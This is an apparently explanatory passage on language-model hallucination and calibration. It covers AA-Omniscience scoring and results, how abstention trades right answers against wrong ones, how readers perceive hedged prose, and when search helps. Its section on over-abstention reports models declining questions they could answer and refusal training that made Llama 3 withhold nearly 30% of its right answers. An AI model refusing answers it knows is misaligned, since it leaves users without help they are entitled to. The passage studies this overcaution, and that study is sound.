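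Suppose all three models state 90% confidence in every answer. The original is then overconfident by 33 points, the model that knows more by 23, and the model that declines more by 10. Overconfidence shrinks even though stated confidence stays the same. The original could also become calibrated on average, without new knowledge or more refusals, by stating 57% confidence instead. It would still give 30 wrong answers, but users would know how often to expect one.

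### Early findings on size

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

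*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, compared early models with ones that developers had enlarged and trained to follow instructions. The early models often avoided questions. According to a summary titled *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, the later ones gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including on difficult questions, where human supervisors frequently missed the errors. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Spanish university UOC, told Science Media Centre Spain that the larger models did tend to perform better on difficult tasks. So a model could be more capable and still be less likely to decline a question it couldn't answer correctly.

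Zhou and colleagues compared models that differed in both size and post-training, so it is hard to say which of the two reduced avoidance. They later collected dozens of examples from newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which still rarely avoided tasks beyond their ability. They call these examples anecdotal, so the examples show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

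### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

A newer benchmark, released in November 2025 by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, makes it possible to separate knowledge from abstention. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications. They were meant to cover things that only an expert in the field would know. For example, one requires the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

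The models have no search or other tools. Their instructions ask for just the answer, without an explanation, and tell them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the two main measures besides accuracy are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

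hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions.

Both measures favor models that decline to answer, though to different degrees. A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate and a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. In the summer of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed, at 1%. A low rate is therefore impressive only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

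AA-Omniscience doesn't measure stated confidence. Models are instructed to give only the answer, which leaves them no room to hedge. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them correct. The grader must count this as not attempted, so a useful, honestly uncertain reply scores the same as a bare "I don't know".

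The benchmark also has no matching set of easy questions about famous subjects, and it does not record how often each fact appears in training text, so it can show how models behave on specialist details but cannot measure the calibration gap. Jackson and colleagues add that many sources come from English-speaking countries and that questions written by GPT-5 could favour OpenAI's models.

### Results from late 2025 to late 2026

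On the original questions, the highest accuracy rose quickly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the lead at 39% in the paper. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first at 57%, and by summer Claude Fable 5 led with 65%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the latest version, from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and drops earlier ones that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

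These figures are enough to work out how often some models were wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of questions (68 − 46). Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is its accuracy, then

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

which gives an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to about 5% of questions. The table applies the same arithmetic to earlier models. All figures are rounded percentages, and the last column leaves out partially correct answers.

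| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | 50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 53 | 40 | 7 | 85 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62 | 72 |
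| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 76 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 93 |

One model can be more accurate than another and still give about as many wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's and that its net score was 13. Gemini 3 Pro must therefore have answered about 40% of questions wrongly, roughly as many as Grok 4. It knew many more of the facts but hardly ever declined to answer when it didn't know.

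The last column matters most to someone reading the answers, because if a model states every answer without hedging, the reader has no reason to trust one more than another. More than half of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The newer models are therefore much less misleading on this kind of question, even if they still sound sure of everything they state.

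Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%. But it is not among the top three for net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right and left about half or more without a full answer.

Models' rankings also varied by subject, which overall scores don't show. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A ranking based on medicine or physics would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for questions about obscure case law.

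### Successive models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies, though not the differences between model versions.

Anthropic's models improved steadily on the original questions. The net score was 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 according to Doroshenko, 37 for Opus 5 and 43 for Fable 5. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Opus 5, accuracy rose by 25 points and wrong answers fell by 7 points, but the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 62%.

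This resembles the case of the made-up model that learned answers it used to withhold. The share of questions with a partial answer or none fell from 33% to 15%, so much of the increase in right answers probably came from questions that the older model had declined. Opus 5 may also have guessed more readily on the questions it still couldn't answer. We can't separate the two explanations using totals alone, because that would require comparing the models question by question.

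Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares successive Claude models on the public portion of AA-Omniscience, without search. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 (57 on Artificial Analysis's scale), slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error.

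The net score barely changed, so the newer model must have given about one more wrong answer for every additional right one. On these questions, the update made the model answer more often but not more reliably.

The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 improved on a different kind of hallucination. In an automated audit, it was significantly less likely than earlier Claude models to misstate the contents of files or previous messages. A model can evidently get better at reporting what a document contains while becoming more likely to guess at facts it has to recall from memory.

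Anthropic's scores don't match those from Artificial Analysis. Mythos 5 scored slightly above 57 in Anthropic's test, but Fable 5, its more heavily safeguarded counterpart, scored 43 in Artificial Analysis's independent test. Jackson and colleagues chose the public questions to give results close to those of the full set, so the choice of questions probably explains little of the difference. Fable 5 also routes some requests to an older model, and the two companies may have used different settings or graders. Comparing scores from different testers is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

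Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on difficult questions written by people. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly without search, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's digest of the Mythos Preview system card. This is further evidence of a large gain in knowledge.

OpenAI's models show that abstention can improve without any such gain. GPT-5 had a net score of about −10, while GPT-5.1, released a few months later, scored above zero. No model in the paper exceeded 39% accuracy, so GPT-5.1 can't have got more questions right than GPT-5. Its rate of wrong answers must have been at least 10 points lower, leaving more questions without a full answer. The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA suggested something similar, since the two models knew about the same amount but declined to answer at very different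 rates.

The same two generations showed the opposite result in ordinary conversations. The news site Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, based on prompts that resemble typical ChatGPT conversations. The share of incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These rates are much lower than the error rates on AA-Omniscience, and a user who judged the models by everyday questions would have missed the improvement on specialist ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used real conversations that users had flagged, as thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5*, so its results can't be compared with Anthropic's either.

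Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of about 85% in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% about a year later. The questions changed in between, but that probably explains little of the drop. Removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy without affecting its hallucination rate, because that rate's denominator excludes correct answers. Command A+, which is near the top of both lists, had a rate of 14% on both versions of the questions.

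### What size can and cannot explain

Size has most clearly affected knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size among models whose developers publish parameter counts. That fits Kandpal and colleagues' findings, and would be expected if larger models have more room to store rare facts. After Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, revealed that Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that size may also have helped the model reach the highest accuracy in late 2025.

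Later results do not directly test Kandpal and colleagues' estimate that models would have to grow enormously to handle rare facts. AA-Omniscience selects questions for difficulty, and an expert-level fact may still appear in hundreds of documents. Newer models can also reason before they answer, which Calderon and colleagues found helps models recall facts they have already stored. Some of the progress on obscure topics may therefore have come from better recall rather than greater size.

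Abstention does not follow size in the same way. In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and a 9-billion-parameter model from Nvidia had a higher net score than some larger ones. Llama 3.1 405B was among the models with low hallucination rates, although Zhou and colleagues list it among models that fail to avoid hard tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that AA-Omniscience includes an explicit invitation to admit ignorance. Zhou and colleagues' finding that models avoid fewer questions as they develop therefore holds for some model families but not all. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, left more questions without a full answer than Gemini 3 Pro did.

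There is much less evidence about stated confidence, partly because few developers seem to publish calibration results. In the legal test, GPT-6 Luna was still highly confident when it chose wrong options. Better scores on AA-Omniscience don't yet show that newer models express doubt more accurately.

Incentives have also changed. When AA-Omniscience appeared, it was not part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of several benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it now makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Suppose a model has accuracy c and hallucination rate h, and could either decline a question or give an answer with probability p of being right. Under these weights, answering raises its score only if

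p > 1 / (3 − 2c − h)

The threshold is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with zero on tests that give no credit for abstaining. The scoring that produces the 58% threshold is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted leaderboards to adopt.

Under this formula, a model that knows a lot but declines little can score lower after answering one more question correctly. Claude Fable 5.1's threshold is slightly above 100%, so its combined score would fall a little if it correctly answered a question it used to decline. The denominator is again the cause, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by fewer unknown questions.

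None of this explains why the hallucination rate fell so far between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon. Google could have changed the model's size, training text, post-training or way of reasoning, and any of these might affect how often it declines to answer. The cause of the gains in knowledge at every developer is also unclear. A newer model may know an obscure fact because it has more parameters or because its training text mentions the fact more often. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, give them identical post-training, and record their stated confidence about facts that appear in that text once, ten times and a thousand times.

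## What admitting ignorance costs, and when search can help

Gemini 4 Carbon gave few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, but it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and it probably could have answered some of those correctly. A model's confidence only partly predicts whether its answer is right, so training it to decline whenever its confidence is low will lose right answers along with wrong ones.

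### The price of a higher threshold

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 obscure questions right if it answered them all. It assigns 10% confidence to 30 of its answers, 30% to another 30, 50% to 10, 70% to 20 and 90% to the last 10. The model is perfectly calibrated, so 3 of the 30 answers at 10% are right, as are 9 of the 10 at 90%. The table shows what happens if the model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below a given level.

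| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (answers everything) | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| 30% | 37 | 33 | 3 | 53% |
| 50% | 28 | 12 | 12 | 70% |
| 70% | 23 | 7 | 17 | 77% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 31 | 90% |

Raising the threshold to 30% removes 27 wrong answers and 3 right ones, while the last step, from 70% to 90%, removes 6 wrong answers and 14 right ones. In general, declining answers at a calibrated confidence of c removes (1 − c)/c wrong answers for each right one. That ratio is nine at 10% confidence and one at 50%.

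The best threshold, like Kalai and colleagues' penalties, depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone settling a bet about a film might want all 100 answers, while a nurse checking a dose might want only the ten at 90%. A developer has to serve both with the same model.

How many right answers a model loses by abstaining also depends on discrimination, meaning how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores in the example have an AUROC of 0.81, and with a threshold of 50% the model declines 60 questions and loses 12 right answers. If it declined 60 questions at random, it would lose 24 on average. Training that mainly lowers a model's confidence across the board, as RLCR did in Lee and Lee's tests, therefore does little to reduce this loss. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 40% would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold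 of 50% it would decline every question.

### How much real models withhold

A model over-abstains when it declines questions it would have answered correctly. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter fewer right answers when it was free to abstain than when it was told to guess, but it avoided nearly ten wrong answers for each right one it withheld. Some of the extra right answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case abstaining lost fewer reliable answers than the drop suggests.

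The trade was less favourable for models that answered more questions correctly. Per 100 questions, Kalai and colleagues' consistency check removed about 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers, but also 10 of its 71 right ones. That is about two wrong answers removed for each right one lost, compared with about four for GPT-5, which had more wrong answers to remove.

Training a model to refuse can do more harm than that. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training made Llama 3 withhold nearly 30% of its right answers.

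These losses matter commercially because users easily notice a refusal but may never discover a wrong date in an obscure biography. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said on a company podcast reported by IBM Think that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is "not very useful either". She wants rewards and tests that help developers choose a balance between constant refusal and constant guessing. IBM sells language models, so it has a stake in how useful they seem, but the worked example leads to the same conclusion.

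Santosh Vempala, Kalai's co-author, told IBM Think that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong next token during pretraining. But he said researchers don't fully understand why ordinary log-loss produces such good text, so they can't tell whether the change would make models worse overall.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. Wang and colleagues' model would not meet this standard, because it became underconfident about school mathematics after its preparatory training.

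In the same document, Askell and Carlsmith write that caution has drawbacks. They reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and say that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. They also count deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as dishonest. They acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. According to the company's 2025 summary of the hallucination paper, it is better under the Model Spec to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

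Neither norm specifies how many right answers a model should give up to avoid one wrong answer, so developers still have to choose that number in training. Anthropic's norm also requires a model's confidence to match the evidence and its words to match that confidence. A model can meet one requirement and fail the other, and most calibration training works on the first.

### Why a calibrated number may not calibrate the prose

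If a model could hedge well, it would not need to decline so often. It could give all 100 answers in the example with its confidence in each and let readers apply their own thresholds, so no right answer would be withheld. But most chatbot answers are prose, and a model that states accurate confidence percentages when asked may not convey the same confidence in its prose.

One reason is that calibration rewards act on the model's stated confidence. The RLCR formula uses only that number, q, and whether the answer is correct. A model could therefore earn a good reward for writing a detailed, assured account of someone's early life and then adding a confidence of 30%. If the chatbot's interface hides that figure, or the user never asks for one, the user sees only the account.

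Words are also less precise than numbers. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, the word can't be calibrated for both. A single hedge is also a poor fit for a long answer. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. "I'm fairly sure" fits each claim but not the biography as a whole. A single hedge also doesn't show which claim in an answer is most likely to be wrong.

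Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much readers pick up on a model's uncertainty. Their term "calibration gap" refers to the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, not to a difference between well-known and obscure topics.

In their first experiment, 122 people read questions along with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers measured each model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants didn't see.

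The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much. So the probabilities contained useful information about likely errors, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed very little of it.

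A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty.

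Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence, with "not sure" for low probabilities and "sure" for high ones. In these ratings, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at picking out errors. This was a simulation using existing ratings, with cutoffs chosen to work well, and the models are now old. Still, it suggests that people can use expressions of doubt if they accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

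The experiment also shows that the certainty a model expresses can easily differ from its actual confidence, since the models wrote with whatever level of certainty the prompt specified. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A model trained to hedge could also invent reasons for its doubt.

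### When good writing outweighs errors

Readers also respond to cues that have nothing to do with certainty. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that communication scientists there found users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Because the two systems differed in both style and accuracy, the result doesn't show that users missed every error, only that they valued good writing about as much as correct answers.

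Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found a related effect with health advice, according to McVerry's (2026) Penn State article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants used a fake health assistant that sometimes gave false information, such as that ginger could work better than chemotherapy against cancer. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, one version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while another gave flat, instant answers. People trusted the friendlier version more, even when it was wrong. Sundar attributes this to conversation suppressing a common assumption that machines lack human judgment.

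Neither study varied how obscure the topic was. But the effect should be strongest where readers know least, since someone who already knows the answer can ignore the style. So making a chatbot warmer and more fluent may undo some of the benefit of better-calibrated wording, particularly on obscure topics.

### When search helps

Even when a model expresses doubt about the right answers, the warning is of limited use to readers who have no other source to check. In the multiple-choice tests by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave their own answers after reading the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Training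 a model to express its confidence better would not have given them the facts they lacked.

Retrieval can supply obscure facts that a model hasn't learned. In a typical system, software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. This avoids the limits that make obscure facts hard to learn, including Guo and Li's memory limit. A model usually has to see a fact several times in training to remember it, but a search engine needs to find only one page. A birthday that appears in a single online biography is close to the worst case for a model working from memory, but it's easy to answer correctly once the biography is in the prompt.

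Search helps least when the fact is missing from the documents or wrong in them. A stranger's birthday may not be online. An obscure footballer may share a name with a better-known politician whose page ranks first. One website may have copied a wrong date from another, so the two appear to confirm each other. An empty result can still give the model a reason to say it found no record. But a search for an invented term such as "entermolecule chemistry" may return pages about nuclear chemistry, and a model could build a convincing definition from those.

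A model also has to decide whether to search. Let p be its chance of being right from memory, s its chance of being right after a search, and k the cost of searching, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Searching is worthwhile when

p < s − k

If s is 70% and k is 10%, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 60%. In the example with 100 questions, it would search on 70 and answer 30 from memory. The table compares this policy with others, both for good sources, which lead to a right answer 70% of the time, and for poor ones, which do so 30% of the time.

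| Policy | Searches | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Always search, good sources | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Search below 60% confidence, good sources | 70 | 72 | 28 |
| Always search, poor sources | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Search below 60% confidence, poor sources | 70 | 44 | 56 |

With good sources, selective searching raises the number of right answers from 40 to 72, whereas declining to answer the 70 searched questions would leave only 23. Selective searching also does slightly better than searching every time, because it keeps the model's most reliable answers. With poor sources, most of the benefit disappears, and searching every time is worse than never searching. Poor sources may also make the remaining errors more persuasive, since 49 of the 56 wrong answers would come with a source.

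The example assumes that a search is equally likely to succeed on every question. But the subjects a model is least accurate on may also have the fewest good pages, so s could be lowest on the questions where search is most needed.

None of the selective policies work unless the model is less confident in some answers than in others. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 90% would never search, and would stay at 40 right answers however good the sources were. Deciding when to search therefore depends on the same internal signals as deciding when to abstain, and familiar names can cause errors in both. If Claude 3.5 Haiku used its "known answer" features to decide when to search, it might look up a paper by the little-known Josh Batson but answer from memory about one by the famous Andrej Karpathy.

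A developer can avoid that problem by making the model search every time, but this makes answers slower and more expensive. Even after searching, the model has to recognize when it is unsure whether a page is about the right person and supports the answer. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 suggested that reading a document accurately and knowing when to guess are separate skills. AA-Omniscience doesn't let models search, so it can't measure how well they judge what they find.

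Soule expects hallucinations to persist and argues for tools and verification layers outside the model to detect statements that the supplied documents don't support. IBM Think also describes Larimar, an IBM research project that gives a model a memory its operators can edit without retraining the model. They could use it to correct a wrong date about an obscure person, but only after somebody had noticed the error and found the correct date.

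Users often have to do the last check themselves. Digital Trends reports that in the Penn State study, offering a button to verify the chatbot's claims had almost no effect by itself. People who used the button trusted the chatbot much less afterwards, though some of them may have been more sceptical to begin with. When participants could choose whether to check, half didn't.
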